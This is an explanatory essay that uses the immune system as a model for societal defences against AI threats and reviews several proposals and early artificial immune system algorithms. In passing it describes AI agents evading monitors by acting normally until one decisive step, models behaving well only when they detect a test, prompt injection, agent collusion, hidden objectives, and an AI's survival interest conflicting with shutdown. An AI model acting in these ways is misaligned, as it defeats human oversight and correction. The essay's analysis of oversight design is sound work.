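# Immune systems as a model for defending society against AI threats

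## How does an immune system protect a body?

A societal immune system is a set of defences, spread through a society, that detect AI-related threats, respond to them and improve with experience. No such institution exists. Writers on AI use the phrase as a comparison when they discuss AI-enabled attacks, manipulation, and AI agents (AI models that pursue a task by using tools as well as producing text) that act outside their instructions. Computer scientists made a similar comparison earlier, and since the early 1990s they have written artificial immune systems, programs modelled on immune mechanisms.

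Both groups borrow from a fairly small part of immunology. A human body constantly meets microbes, many of them new to it, and usually clears them without any organ directing the work and without destroying its own tissue. An infant with a severely defective adaptive immune system, the part that learns, will soon die unless doctors isolate the infant from infection (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002, *The Adaptive Immune System*).

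### The first hours of an infection

Suppose someone steps on a nail and bacteria get through the skin that had kept them out. Inside the foot they meet innate immunity, a set of fast, inherited defences that respond to features shared by many invaders. A group of around 30 blood proteins, called complement, coats the bacteria with protein fragments. Macrophages, scavenging cells that live in almost all tissues, bind to this coating and engulf the bacteria.

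Macrophages also carry sensors that work without a coating. There are fewer than 100 types, and their genes stay the same throughout life, according to W. W. Norton's *Principles of innate immunity*, part of a standard textbook. They bind molecules that many microbes carry and the body's own cells lack, such as the lipopolysaccharides in some bacterial cell walls. Microbes have kept these molecules through evolution, so fixed sensors keep working. Some sensors respond to damage instead. They react to ATP, a molecule that normally stays inside cells, when it leaks out.

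When a macrophage's sensors bind something, the cell releases cytokines, proteins that change how nearby cells behave. Blood vessels in the foot begin to leak fluid, and their walls grow sticky. Neutrophils, the most numerous cells of innate immunity, crawl out of the blood into the wound. The foot turns red, hot and swollen. This response begins within minutes and lasts for days; an immunology textbook from Wolters Kluwer describes it as the main defence for the first two to three days. Most infections end at this stage, as W. W. Norton's *Elements of the Immune System and Their Roles in Defense* notes.

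### Choosing and multiplying the cells that match

If the bacteria persist, the body then depends on adaptive immunity, which is slower but learns to recognise a particular invader and remembers it. This is done by lymphocytes, white blood cells of two main types, T cells and B cells. Each lymphocyte carries one kind of receptor, and the receptors differ from cell to cell. According to W. W. Norton's *Principles of adaptive immunity*, one person has 100 million or more different receptors at any one time.

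No genome has room for a separate gene for each receptor, so every developing lymphocyte cuts and rejoins its own DNA, combining pieces from a few hundred inherited gene segments. These combinations produce thousands of different protein chains. Each receptor pairs two chains, which allows millions of different receptors, and the random addition or loss of DNA letters where the segments join raises the number much further. Receptors form this way without exposure to any microbe, so the body has, by chance, matching receptors even for invaders that neither it nor its ancestors have met.

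The drawback is that matching cells are very rare. A mouse has perhaps a few hundred for any given antigen (the immunologists' word for whatever a receptor binds), far too few to stop an infection. These cells also have to find the antigen. In the foot, dendritic cells swallow bacteria, break them down and display the fragments on their surface. The dendritic cells then travel through the lymph vessels to a lymph node behind the knee. T and B cells constantly circulate through such nodes, and most leave without binding anything.

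A T cell that binds a displayed fragment stops moving and, given the right conditions, starts to divide. It divides two to four times a day for three to five days. Ten doublings turn one cell into 1,024, which is close to the W. W. Norton textbook's figure of about 1,000. The immune system thus multiplies and refines the detectors that have matched an invader, a process called clonal selection. The immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed it in the 1950s, before anyone knew what the receptors were.

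The offspring then specialise. Cytotoxic T cells kill infected cells, and helper T cells activate macrophages and B cells. B cells that have bound the antigen become plasma cells, usually after a helper T cell activates them, and release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. Other B cells keep dividing in the lymph node, where their antibody genes mutate and the variants that bind most strongly become the most common, a process called affinity maturation. T cells also multiply during a response, but their receptors are not refined in this way.

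Adaptive immune cells take four to six days to multiply and specialise, so a first adaptive response becomes effective only about a week after infection. Until then, the body depends on its innate defences.

Once the antigen has gone, most of the new cells die, but some survive as memory cells. If the same bacterium infects the body again, many more matching cells are present than the first time, and memory T cells are easier to activate. The second response therefore starts sooner and produces far more antibody. Protection can last a lifetime, but it is specific to the antigen that prompted it. When experimenters immunise an animal with one antigen and later inject a mixture of that antigen and a new one, the animal quickly makes a lot of antibody to the old one, while its response to the new one is as slow and weak as any first response.

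### How a body avoids attacking itself

Because immune receptors are random, some of them bind the body's own molecules. Immunologists use "self" for what the immune system should leave alone and "nonself" for what it should treat as foreign. Tolerance refers to the mechanisms that keep the immune system from attacking self or harmless things. Autoimmunity occurs when those mechanisms fail and the immune system attacks the body.

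The earliest safeguard operates in the thymus, an organ in the upper chest where T cells mature. A young T cell that binds strongly to the body's own molecules dies there, and B cells go through a similar process in the bone marrow. Making detectors at random and discarding those that react to the body itself is called negative selection. Computer scientists later copied it as the negative selection algorithm.

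The immunologist Polly Matzinger (1994), in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family*, described the trade-off in setting how strongly a cell must bind before the thymus kills it. If the thymus kills only cells that bind more strongly than a mature cell must bind to respond, dangerous cells escape. If it also kills cells that bind much more weakly than that, the body loses many useful detectors. Estimates that she cited, and called tentative, put the threshold for deletion 10 to 100 times below the threshold for activation. Wherever the threshold lies, weak binders survive, so deletion reduces the number of self-reactive cells without eliminating them, and new lymphocytes arrive every day. Healthy people carry antibodies to their own DNA, and T cells from healthy individuals will respond to a protein in the insulation of nerves after immunisation with it.

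The body needs a way to keep surviving self-reactive cells idle. A mature T cell needs two signals before it responds. The first comes when its receptor binds something, and the second is a separate confirmation called costimulation. Dendritic cells supply the second signal through surface molecules they make when their innate sensors are triggered. On Matzinger's account, a resting T cell that receives the first signal without the second dies.

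Experimenters ran into this requirement long before they could explain it. A purified protein often provokes no immune response when injected, so to get a strong one they had to mix in killed bacteria or bacterial extracts. Charles Janeway, one of the founders of the modern study of innate immunity, called this practice the immunologist's "dirty little secret".

The second signal indicates only that something is wrong nearby. It doesn't show that a particular fragment is foreign, because a dendritic cell displays fragments of whatever it has taken up, including the body's own proteins. A self-reactive T cell that finds its target on the same dendritic cell during a real infection could therefore get both signals. Once a T cell is active, it no longer needs the second signal, and a cytotoxic T cell will kill whatever its receptor binds. Matzinger concluded that active cells must die or return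 to rest within a fairly short time, because keeping them active permanently would be too dangerous.

Regulatory T cells actively restrain the immune system by suppressing other lymphocytes. The Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet (2025) awarded that year's prize in medicine to Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi for establishing their role. Sakaguchi's group reported the cells in 1995, and the cells also shut down a response after it has run its course, according to the health magazine POZ. The best evidence that the body needs them is that defects in Foxp3, the gene that enables them to function, cause severe autoimmune disease in both mice and humans, according to UTHealth Houston's *2025 Nobel Prize of Physiology and Medicine* (2025). Removing self-reactive T cells in the thymus is evidently not enough to prevent such disease.

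### Foreignness or damage

Immunologists have disagreed for decades about what triggers an immune response. Burnet proposed that the body responds to foreign material, or nonself, and leaves self alone. Around 1990, Janeway narrowed the trigger to infectious nonself, meaning foreign things that carry the molecular patterns common to microbes. Matzinger's danger theory instead holds that alarm signals from the body's own injured or distressed cells trigger the response, regardless of where the antigen came from.

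Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, set out what each account predicts, adapting a comparison of Matzinger's:

| What the immune system meets | Burnet: nonself | Janeway: infectious nonself | Matzinger: danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, harmless | No response | No response | No response |
| Self, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, harmless, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | No response |
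| Nonself, harmless, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | No response |
| Nonself, dangerous, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, dangerous, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | Response |

Burnet's account is weakest at explaining why the immune system tolerates harmless foreign things. The immune system does not usually attack the foreign protein people eat every day or the silicone surgeons implant. A pregnant woman does not reject her fetus, although half of its antigens come from the father. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system* gives the example of tooth brushing, which often lets bacteria into the blood without causing sepsis.

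Janeway's version explains why the body doesn't attack food and silicone, since neither carries microbial patterns. But a transplanted kidney doesn't carry them either, and the recipient's body rejects it unless drugs prevent that. Gut bacteria do carry the patterns, yet enormous numbers of them live in the intestine without provoking an all-out attack. The theory also doesn't explain inflammation without microbes, as in gout. Here Matzinger's idea has experimental support. Injured cells release uric acid, which stimulates dendritic cells, and injecting uric acid with an antigen markedly strengthens the T-cell response.

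Danger theory has problems too, and Pradeu and Cooper describe several. Matzinger attributed the rejection of transplants to the damage done by surgery. But grafting a patient's own skin from one place to another also damages tissue, and the patient does not reject the graft. Colonies of a small marine animal, *Botryllus schlosseri*, reject one another in nature without surgery. Matzinger also held that the immune system ignores tumours because they are healthy, growing cells that release no alarm signals, but later experiments showed that it responds to tumours and eliminates many. Some microbial molecules trigger a response with no accompanying damage. And much of the damage in an infection comes from the immune response itself, so it is hard to see damage as the cause of that response.

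Pradeu and Cooper also object more generally to the word "danger". If every immune response counts as proof that the body sensed a danger, the theory describes responses after the fact and predicts none. Matzinger conceded something similar in 1994, when she called her proposal a perspective that did not immediately suggest new experiments and could not be refuted. The objection has less force against the narrower claim that tissue damage triggers immune responses, which experimenters can test and which holds in some cases.

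The body has sensors for both microbial patterns and injury, and neither foreignness nor damage explains every immune response. A more recent review, *The danger theory of immunity revisited*, treats danger signals as one layer in a hierarchy of tolerance mechanisms that also includes the deletion and inactivation of cells, which seems the safest reading. Anyone who wants to copy the immune system therefore has to choose between detecting unfamiliar things and detecting harm, since the two kinds of detector will raise alarms about different events.

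### The features that people want to copy

Many people who use the immune system as a model are drawn to its lack of central command. It can work this way because its cells signal locally. A macrophage in the foot, for example, releases cytokines that act on nearby cells without instructions from another organ. But the immune system also depends on lymph nodes, where dendritic cells from the wound meet lymphocytes from the whole body. Without lymph nodes, the few hundred lymphocytes that match an antigen would have little chance of finding it.

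The immune system can recognize threats it has never encountered because it generates receptors at random, but the same randomness produces receptors that bind to the body's own molecules. A designer who copies this method also takes on that problem. The immune system learns through changes in its population of cells. T cells that happen to match a threat multiply, but no individual T cell gets better at recognizing it. Among B cells, mutation and competition also improve the match. Most of these cells later die. The survivors serve as the system's memory, so it helps only against the same antigen or a close relative.

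The immune system has more mechanisms for restraining itself than for any other function. Deletion in the thymus, the second signal, the short lives of active cells and the regulatory T cells each stop some harmful responses that the others miss. Even together, they fail in some people, who develop allergies, autoimmune disease or cytokine storms, in which alarm signals injure the patient.

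## What do people propose to build, and which parts of immunity do they borrow?

The idea of an artificial immune defence for a whole society is older than the current concern about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worried that microscopic self-replicating machines might spread faster than anyone could respond. He proposed an automated defence, which he called an "active shield", made of other tiny machines that would destroy the dangerous ones, somewhat like white blood cells. Drexler also saw that intelligent opponents could design around a shield, so its builders would have to keep attacking it themselves in the laboratory. Neither the self-replicating machines nor the machines to fight them exist.

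Recent proposals deal with hackers, AI agents and faulty AI models. They use the word "immune" for quite different designs, so it helps to ask what stands in for the body in each one, what counts as an invader, and who decides how to respond.

### Learning what normal activity looks like

The plainest recent version is the "digital immune system" in Ali Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and relies largely on AI companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Nouri thinks both policies help but can't be enough, because AI is easy to copy and adapt, and nobody can enforce rules on openly available models. He therefore wants a third policy, which he calls defensive AI. Models would run inside important systems, learn what normal activity looks like, and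 contain whatever departs from it, possibly before a person has noticed.

The body here is the country's digital infrastructure, broadly defined, and the invader is anyone who uses AI to attack it. Nouri's examples use different kinds of detectors. On a power grid, a model would learn the equipment's usual measurements and raise an alarm at odd voltages or at code running unexpectedly in a substation. This is close to Burnet's idea of nonself, since anything unfamiliar is suspect. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, a model would compare every requested sequence with a regularly updated database of pathogen fragments. This is more like the fixed sensors of innate immunity, or like memory, and it works best against threats that are already listed. For disinformation, Nouri wants models that detect synthetic images and coordinated bots before their posts spread, though he concedes that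 current tools are not keeping up.

Some of this already exists. Banks use models that flag unusual card payments within milliseconds, and email providers use similar ones against phishing. Nouri also points to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The finalists' programs found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, plus 18 that nobody had known about, according to IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 9月号* (2026), a security bulletin from a Japanese government agency. The programs took 45 minutes on average to produce and apply a patch. They searched code for mistakes and repaired them but didn't watch a running system for intruders, so the contest is better evidence for automated repair than for Nouri's grid monitor.

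His policy steps are mostly about getting such tools into use. He wants the government to fund specialised models, and he wants a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and companies to test them. Small utilities, schools and local governments would get help installing them. Scientists and frontline operators would help design and update the tools. Developers would have to harden the defensive models against tampering, because they would handle sensitive data deep inside critical infrastructure.

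Nouri doesn't say who would decide when a model may shut something down; presumably the operator of each system would. He also doesn't discuss false alarms, which is a serious gap. His DNA monitor would halt production when it found toxin genes or "unusual combinations", but a laboratory that designs new proteins routinely orders unusual combinations.

### AI systems that monitor one another

The most detailed design comes from Japan, where the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter promotes what it calls the AI Immune System. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) set up the group in January 2026, and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo chairs it. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *About a defensive-AI network to protect Ais* (Okajima and Yamakawa, 2024), proposed a related idea of putting a defensive device into every system that contains AI and linking the devices in a network.

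In the newer design, the body is a society in which large numbers of AI agents deal with one another. The invader is an agent that behaves dangerously, or a person who uses AI to cause a catastrophe. The Chapter's main argument for AI monitoring is speed. According to its essay *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, an error can pass through 50 or more connected systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and can act only after thirty minutes. The essay gives no source for these figures. It also describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had tens of thousands of them within a week. Attackers there manipulated reputations and used prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads, intended to turn it against its user) faster than the operators could respond.

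The Chapter's overview, *AI Immune System (AIS)*, describes a system with four layers. Suppose an agent that assesses insurance claims starts to behave oddly. An edge sensor, a lightweight program that monitors agents' logs and use of computing resources, detects the change and reports it to a local guardian. The guardian combines signals from several sensors and can take immediate action, such as isolating the agent or slowing it down. If the case needs wider judgement, it goes to a regional hub, where many computers vote under a protocol meant to reach agreement in one to three seconds even when attackers control some of the computers. A global network collects threat patterns from every region and sends revised policies back down. The whole response should take 15 to 30 seconds.

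The sensors would mostly measure how unusual an agent is. One planned component converts an agent's behaviour into a long list of numbers and checks how far it is from an established baseline. Another verifies where the agent's code came from and how it has changed. Responses would escalate in steps from dialogue to restriction to isolation, and humans would judge the most serious cases.

This resembles an immune system in some respects. The regional vote works a little like a T cell's second signal, although a local guardian doesn't have to wait for it. The global layer, which sends instructions downward, has no counterpart in immunity, and the Chapter itself named it after the nervous system. People would judge the most serious cases, even though they are the slowest to act. By the Chapter's own figures they need half an hour, so the plan depends on isolation to contain those cases in the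 meantime.

People would also decide less over time. In 2026 and 2027 the system would only detect and recommend. From then until about 2032 it would handle known threats automatically and leave new ones to people, and by 2035 it would run almost by itself. The Chapter argues that the standards people set for judging agents are failing, because models memorise test questions and can tell when someone is testing them. It also accepts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people can't explain, predict or control sufficiently advanced AI. It concludes that standards should instead emerge from dealings among AI systems and people. It reasons that AI systems share an interest in stability and their own survival, whatever else they want, so they would have less reason to evade standards tied to that interest.

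I find two gaps in this argument.

An interest in survival doesn't settle which behaviour counts as dangerous, and an agent's interest in surviving can conflict with people's interest in switching it off. The comparison with immunity doesn't help either, because a young T cell has no influence on the standard by which the thymus kills it. The Chapter admits that people may not find the resulting standards acceptable and describes its work on this problem as "raising a probability, not providing a guarantee", so it remains open whose interests the system would serve.

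Yampolskiy has also argued that AI monitors would fail, mainly because nobody can predict what new abilities an AI system will acquire. The Chapter replies that its monitors wouldn't need to predict them, because they would detect dangerous behaviour once it began, much as a macrophage binds a bacterium without understanding it. This works if the behaviour looks unusual from outside and leaves time to stop it. An agent could defeat the monitors by acting normally until it could do its damage in one step. The Chapter answers that fooling many monitors at once is exponentially harder than fooling one, but this is true only if the monitors make their mistakes independently.

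So far the Chapter has tested only a small part of the design. The overview described a planned three-stage contest in which entrants would look for agents colluding over insurance assessments, at first openly, then in code, and optionally as a cartel. The Chapter's announcement, *AI Immune System: Detection Challenge — Now Open* (2026), describes the simpler contest that opened, in which entrants had to label conversations between agents as harmful or harmless. The company bitgrit hosted it from 1 April to 31 May 2026, with $3,000 in prizes, and barred entrants from using commercial AI services. The organisers planned to name winners on 30 June, but by early October they had apparently published neither winners nor scores.

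The contest included harmless cooperation between agents, so entrants had to avoid false alarms as well as misses. But they trained their programs on labelled examples, so a good score would mainly show that a program could recognise harm similar to those examples. It would be much weaker evidence that the program could recognise unfamiliar threats, which are the reason for borrowing from immunity. The 15 to 30 seconds and the rapid voting are still targets, with no published measurements.

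### Looking for faults inside one model

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) applies the comparison on a much smaller scale. The body is a single AI model, and the threat is misalignment, meaning that the model doesn't behave as people want it to. Misalignment usually arises during training, so it is more like a tumour than an infection.

Reis and La Cava describe two groups of researchers who rarely work together. One group studies a model's inputs and outputs. This is practical, but a model may behave well only when it detects a test, and some damage doesn't show up in test scores. In one study they cite, medical models trained on text containing misinformation matched models trained without it on standard benchmarks. The other group examines the activity inside the model. This can reveal things that don't appear in the outputs, but it becomes much harder as models grow,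 and it mostly finds concepts that researchers already know to look for. Reis and La Cava want developers to combine the two methods and use the results of each to interpret the results of the other.

They list many matches between immunity, computer security and AI. Antibody diversity corresponds to using many detection methods, and helper T cells correspond to coordination between them. B-cell mutation corresponds to updating the methods as models become deceptive in new ways. Unlike Nouri, they also borrow the immune system's restraint. Under "negative selection", they recommend turning down detectors that raise too many false alarms, because the people who maintain a model will otherwise stop paying attention. Negative selection in the thymus deletes cells before they leave it, so turning down a detector already in use is closer to what regulatory T cells do, but the purpose is the same.

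They acknowledge that combining methods takes more computing power, can produce results that are hard to reconcile, and adds another source of false alarms with each detector. If ten independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless cases, about 9.6% of those cases will trigger at least one detector.

Reis and La Cava's most useful principle is that developers should not check a model with the same kind of method they used to correct it. Training against a test removes the faults the test can find but may leave others in place, so passing the test afterwards means very little. They illustrate this with a cleaner and a health inspector who search a room for insects under the same ceiling light, while the insects hide under the sofas. The argument is good and doesn't depend on immunology.

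Reis and La Cava have not built a system, but they cite encouraging experiments. Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a model with a hidden objective, and a team that combined both kinds of method discovered it. Ji and colleagues monitored a model's behaviour and internal activity during training and reported a substantial fall in deception. These results support combining methods, but the experiments didn't test whether a design based on the immune system works better than some other combination. Reis and La Cava call for rigorous comparisons with single methods.

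### Hackers as a source of immunity

Tallam (2025), in *The Cyber Immune System*, focuses less on detectors than on how attackers help strengthen a defence. Hackers expose weaknesses that engineers then repair, much as parasites expose weaknesses in their hosts, which then evolve resistance. Tallam compares penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems, with vaccination. He recommends that governments protect well-meaning hackers from prosecution, expand programmes that pay for reported flaws, and require stress tests for critical infrastructure, as they do for banks.

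These measures are sensible, and organisations already use several of them, but the biological comparison is loose. Tallam treats both evolved resistance and vaccination as examples of systems growing stronger under attack. A host species evolves resistance over generations because its less resistant members die or leave fewer offspring, while a vaccinated person acquires protection within weeks because matching immune cells multiply. A society would accept only the second as a way to learn. Even then, a penetration test protects a company only if somebody decides to fix what the testers find, whereas a vaccinated body responds automatically.

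Tallam also suggests "self-adaptive digital immune systems" that would detect anomalies, remember past attacks and adjust their own rules. The paper proposes them as a direction for future research and gives no design or experiment. Its main case is a breach of the website of DOGE, a US government cost-cutting initiative. The breach is evidence that attackers find overlooked gaps, but not that being attacked made the site more secure.

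### Similar defences without the comparison

Other people have reached similar conclusions without starting from the immune system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also build flood defences. The AI equivalent of cutting emissions is controlling which models developers build and who gets them. That becomes harder as training costs fall. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask how a society can reduce the harm from AI abilities that are already widespread.

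Bernardi and colleagues follow the harm through a chain of events. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets into its files and sells what he finds. Avoidance means making the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can hide its employees' contact details, for example, and the state can threaten punishment. Defence means stopping an attempt from succeeding, through staff training, email warnings or tighter access to sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the damage once the criminal is inside. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of them, adds insurance or compensation for victims.

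The same scheme covers larger threats. A government could counter election manipulation by criminalising interference, helping people to verify genuine recordings and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. To limit the harm from attacks on infrastructure, it could support networks for sharing information about intrusions, while hospitals keep backup power and cities practise restarting the grid. If institutions hand too many important decisions to AI, regulators could require human approval or remove a harmful system from its role. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work.

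Their framework also includes learning. In a repeating cycle, society identifies and assesses a risk, looks for possible responses, then carries some of them out and measures the results. They call the capacity to do this "resilience". The last step is often the slow one. Governments, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Some adaptation happens without a plan. Companies sell more protection against scams when scams increase, for example. Bernardi told Transformer in *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* that he felt "somewhat encouraged" by how much of this adaptation there was. But a society can't wait for an engineered pandemic before it prepares for one. Adaptive immunity has the same limitation, since it starts only after an infection or a vaccine.

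The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of the AI company OpenAI, is funding a similar idea. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* draws on the history of fire and electrical safety. Cities stopped burning down after they acquired fire departments, hydrants and building codes, and electricity became safe through insulated wires, independent testing and common standards. Zaremba wants the same mix of safeguards for AI, but developed much faster. The foundation's programme covers biological threats, computer security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. When he wrote in 2026, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

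Zaremba's biological plans come closest to immunity in substance. Because AI might help people create many different pathogens, the foundation will favour measures that work even if nobody knows which one is coming, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These barriers resemble skin more than lymphocytes. They need no detector and don't attack anything, so they avoid the problem of telling self from nonself.

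### What the comparison contributes

People don't need immunology to see that a society should watch for trouble and learn from it. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, arrived at detection, response and learning from climate policy. The word "immune" also doesn't guarantee a particular design. The security company Kaspersky uses "Cyber Immunity" for guidelines under which companies isolate the parts of an AI agent and block every action they haven't explicitly allowed, as IT-Online reported in *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents* (2026).

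A designer who thinks only about immunity may also overlook useful measures such as deterrence and compensation. Bacteria can't be deterred, so immunity has no counterpart to the threat of prison, which may deter a criminal. It also has nothing like compensation for the healthy cells it damages, but a government that cuts off an innocent company's network may well owe the company money.

Immunology has most to offer on restraint, because it explains in detail how a powerful, distributed defence can be kept from attacking what it protects, but the proposals borrow this part least. Nouri and Tallam borrow detection and memory but have no real counterpart to tolerance. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter proposes a vote and graded responses, and Reis and La Cava propose a rule for oversensitive detectors, but neither has measured how well these would work.

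The proposals also contain little discussion of whether to detect unfamiliar things or damage. Nouri's grid monitor and the Chapter's sensors respond mainly to departures from normal behaviour. The incident reports that Bernardi and colleagues recommend are closer to Matzinger's danger signals, because people file them after something has gone wrong.

| Proposal | What it protects | Threat | Detector | Response | Who decides | What exists |
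|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's active shields | People and their surroundings | Self-replicating machines | Tiny defensive machines | Destroy the replicators | Largely automatic | Nothing |
| Nouri | US infrastructure, laboratories and media | People who misuse AI | Models of normal activity and known attacks | Flag, contain or halt | Not specified | Bank and email filters |
| Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter | A society of people and AI agents | Dangerous agents, and people who cause catastrophes through AI | AI systems that watch one another | Restrict or isolate within 15–30 seconds (target) | People at first, then increasingly AI systems | A design and one contest |
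| Reis and La Cava | One AI model | Misalignment | Tests of behaviour and of internal activity | Correct the model | Presumably its developers | Separate experiments with combined methods |
| Tallam | Computer systems | Hackers | Security testers and adaptive monitoring | Repair weaknesses and adjust rules | Organisations and regulators | Penetration tests and payments for reported flaws |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Society | Harmful use of AI, and loss of control to it | Risk assessments and incident reports | Avoid, defend, remedy | Governments, companies and other institutions | A framework and many separate measures |
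| Zaremba | Society | Pathogens, cyberattacks, unsafe models and harm to young people | Outbreak tracking and independent model tests | Fund prevention, detection and defence | The foundation chooses its grants | Over $130 million in grants being finalised in 2026 |

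## How did computer scientists turn immunity into an algorithm, and how well did it work?

In the 1990s, computer scientists built working programs modeled on the immune system and published measurements of them. The programs also copied negative selection, one of the immune system's restraints. They protected files and small networks, so the results can't settle whether a society could defend itself this way, but they do show what the difficulties are.

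In *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, Kim, Bentley and colleagues (2008) trace this work to three roots: conventional algorithms arranged like an immune system, as in IBM's virus detector; negative selection; and Matzinger's danger theory. Negative selection has been by far the most popular for intrusion detection, and its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From the thymus to a program

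Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, treated computer security as the problem of telling self from nonself. Self was a file or program to be protected, and nonself was any other string of data. Most virus scanners of the time searched for patterns taken from known viruses, so new viruses could get past them. Forrest and colleagues wanted a program that would detect a change regardless of its cause.

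Their method has two phases. In the first, the program cuts the protected file into short strings of equal length, called self strings, and generates random strings of the same length. It compares each random string with every self string, discards any that match, and keeps the rest as detectors. In the second phase, the program repeatedly compares the file with the detectors. No detector matched the original file, so a match means the file has changed. The method works only if the file was clean at the start, and it doesn't detect deletions.

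Two strings match if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. An exact match isn't required because random strings of any useful length are almost never identical. The rule comes from theoretical immunology, where it represents the imperfect fit between a receptor and the molecule it binds. The lower r is, the more strings each detector matches.

Forrest and colleagues illustrated the method with a 16-bit file, cut into 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and with r = 2. The candidates 1000 and 1100 fail because both end in 00, as 0000 does. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any of the four self strings in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If 0011 later changes to 0001, the program raises an alarm because the new string ends in 01, as the detector does.

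### The cost of protecting varied data

The probability P that two random strings match depends on the number of symbols in the alphabet (m), the length of the strings (l) and r. When m⁻ʳ is much smaller than 1, it is approximately:

P ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

For binary strings of length 32 with r = 8, this gives 1/256 × (24 × 1/2 + 1) = 13/256, or about 0.051. The exact value is 0.0502.

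If the program has D detectors, a random new string escapes all of them with probability (1 − P)ᴰ. Setting this equal to the miss rate F that the user will accept, and using the fact that P is small, gives the number of detectors:

D ≈ −ln F / P

A miss rate of 10% therefore requires 2.303/0.051, or about 45 detectors. (Forrest and colleagues used 46.) The formula doesn't include the size of the protected file, so in theory 45 detectors would also be enough for a much larger file.

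The size of the file matters when the program makes the detectors. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the N self strings, and the probability of that is (1 − P)ᴺ. The number of candidates that the program has to try is therefore:

C ≈ −ln F / [P × (1 − P)ᴺ]

With 50 self strings, about 7% of candidates survive, and the program needs roughly 600 candidates. With 200 self strings, only about 3 in 100,000 survive, and it needs about 1.5 million. The number of candidates needed doubles with every 13 or 14 additional self strings. For 1,000 self strings, it exceeds 10²⁴, which is far too many for practical use.

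Forrest and colleagues checked the formulas on random strings, with 1,000 trials for each file size. The program tried an average of 549 candidates to find 46 detectors for 48 self strings, against a predicted 545. For 128 self strings it tried 34,915, against a predicted 33,561. The predicted miss rate was less accurate. It was 9.4% for every file size, but with 128 self strings the detectors missed 15.7% of changes, probably because detectors that survive comparison with a larger file are no longer a random sample of strings and so leave some kinds of change uncovered.

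A designer can avoid the exponential growth by making detectors narrower as self grows. The number of candidates is lowest when P is about 1/N. For 200 self strings, raising r from 8 to 11 lowers P to about 0.0056, and the program needs fewer than 1,300 candidates. But it needs about 410 detectors instead of 45, because each covers less. With this adjustment, the number of detectors grows in proportion to the number of self strings.

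The formulas also assume that self strings are random, but real data are more repetitive. In another test, Forrest and colleagues protected a small program from the DOS operating system, cut into 655 strings of 32 bits. With r = 9, the formula implies that producing ten detectors would take about 100 million candidates, but it took 7,274 on average. The number of candidates needed therefore depends on how varied the protected data are as well as on how much there is. The ten detectors picked up an infection by the Timid virus in all 100 trials, though the test was fairly easy because the virus had added 300 bytes of code, leaving about 76 changed strings to find.

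The method would be hard to apply to a whole society, because normal activity there is extremely varied. The program would discard nearly all broad detectors, because they would match something legitimate. Narrow detectors would survive more often, but the defender would need an enormous number of them.

The larger difficulty is that the algorithm needs a nearly complete sample of self before it starts. A program file is its own complete sample, but nobody has one for everything people may legitimately write, buy or ask an AI model to do. Anything missing from the sample can cause a false alarm later. Negative selection is therefore better suited to the repetitive parts of a society, such as the equipment on a power grid, than to society as a whole.

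### A network with its own lymphocytes

Steven Hofmeyr, a doctoral student at Forrest's university, the University of New Mexico, applied negative selection to computer networks, which are less stable than files. His system, LISYS, looks for intruders. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000), he and Forrest described LISYS as one use of a more general design.

LISYS monitors which computers connect to which. It encodes each new connection as a 49-bit string containing the two computers' addresses and the type of service, such as email. Self is the set of connections that normally occur on the network, and nonself is the far larger set that normally don't. Each computer has its own 100 detectors and can raise an alarm independently.

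A detector begins as a random string and remains immature for four days. If it matches any connection during that time, LISYS deletes it and makes a new one. This is negative selection without a thymus, since LISYS tests each detector against passing network traffic rather than a central collection of self.

A detector that survives becomes mature, but it raises an alarm only after accumulating ten matches, and its count falls by about one a day. Hofmeyr and Forrest chose this rule because attacks tend to produce many odd connections in a short time, while harmless new connections are more scattered. When several detectors on one computer begin to match something, LISYS also lowers the threshold for all the detectors there, imitating the local signalling of cytokines.

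Once a detector reaches the threshold, it sends a message to a human operator, who has a day to confirm the alarm. This confirmation is the second signal, and a detector that receives it may become a memory detector, which lives indefinitely and needs only one match to raise an alarm. When several detectors have reacted to the same connection, the one with the closest match becomes the memory detector. This is a simplified form of clonal selection, without mutation.

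If the operator does nothing after an alarm, LISYS deletes the detector that raised it, so a false alarm requires no action and the same detector can't raise another. LISYS also deletes mature detectors that never raise an alarm, after 14 days on average, and replaces them with new random ones. This turnover changes which connections the system can detect, so a gap in coverage doesn't last indefinitely.

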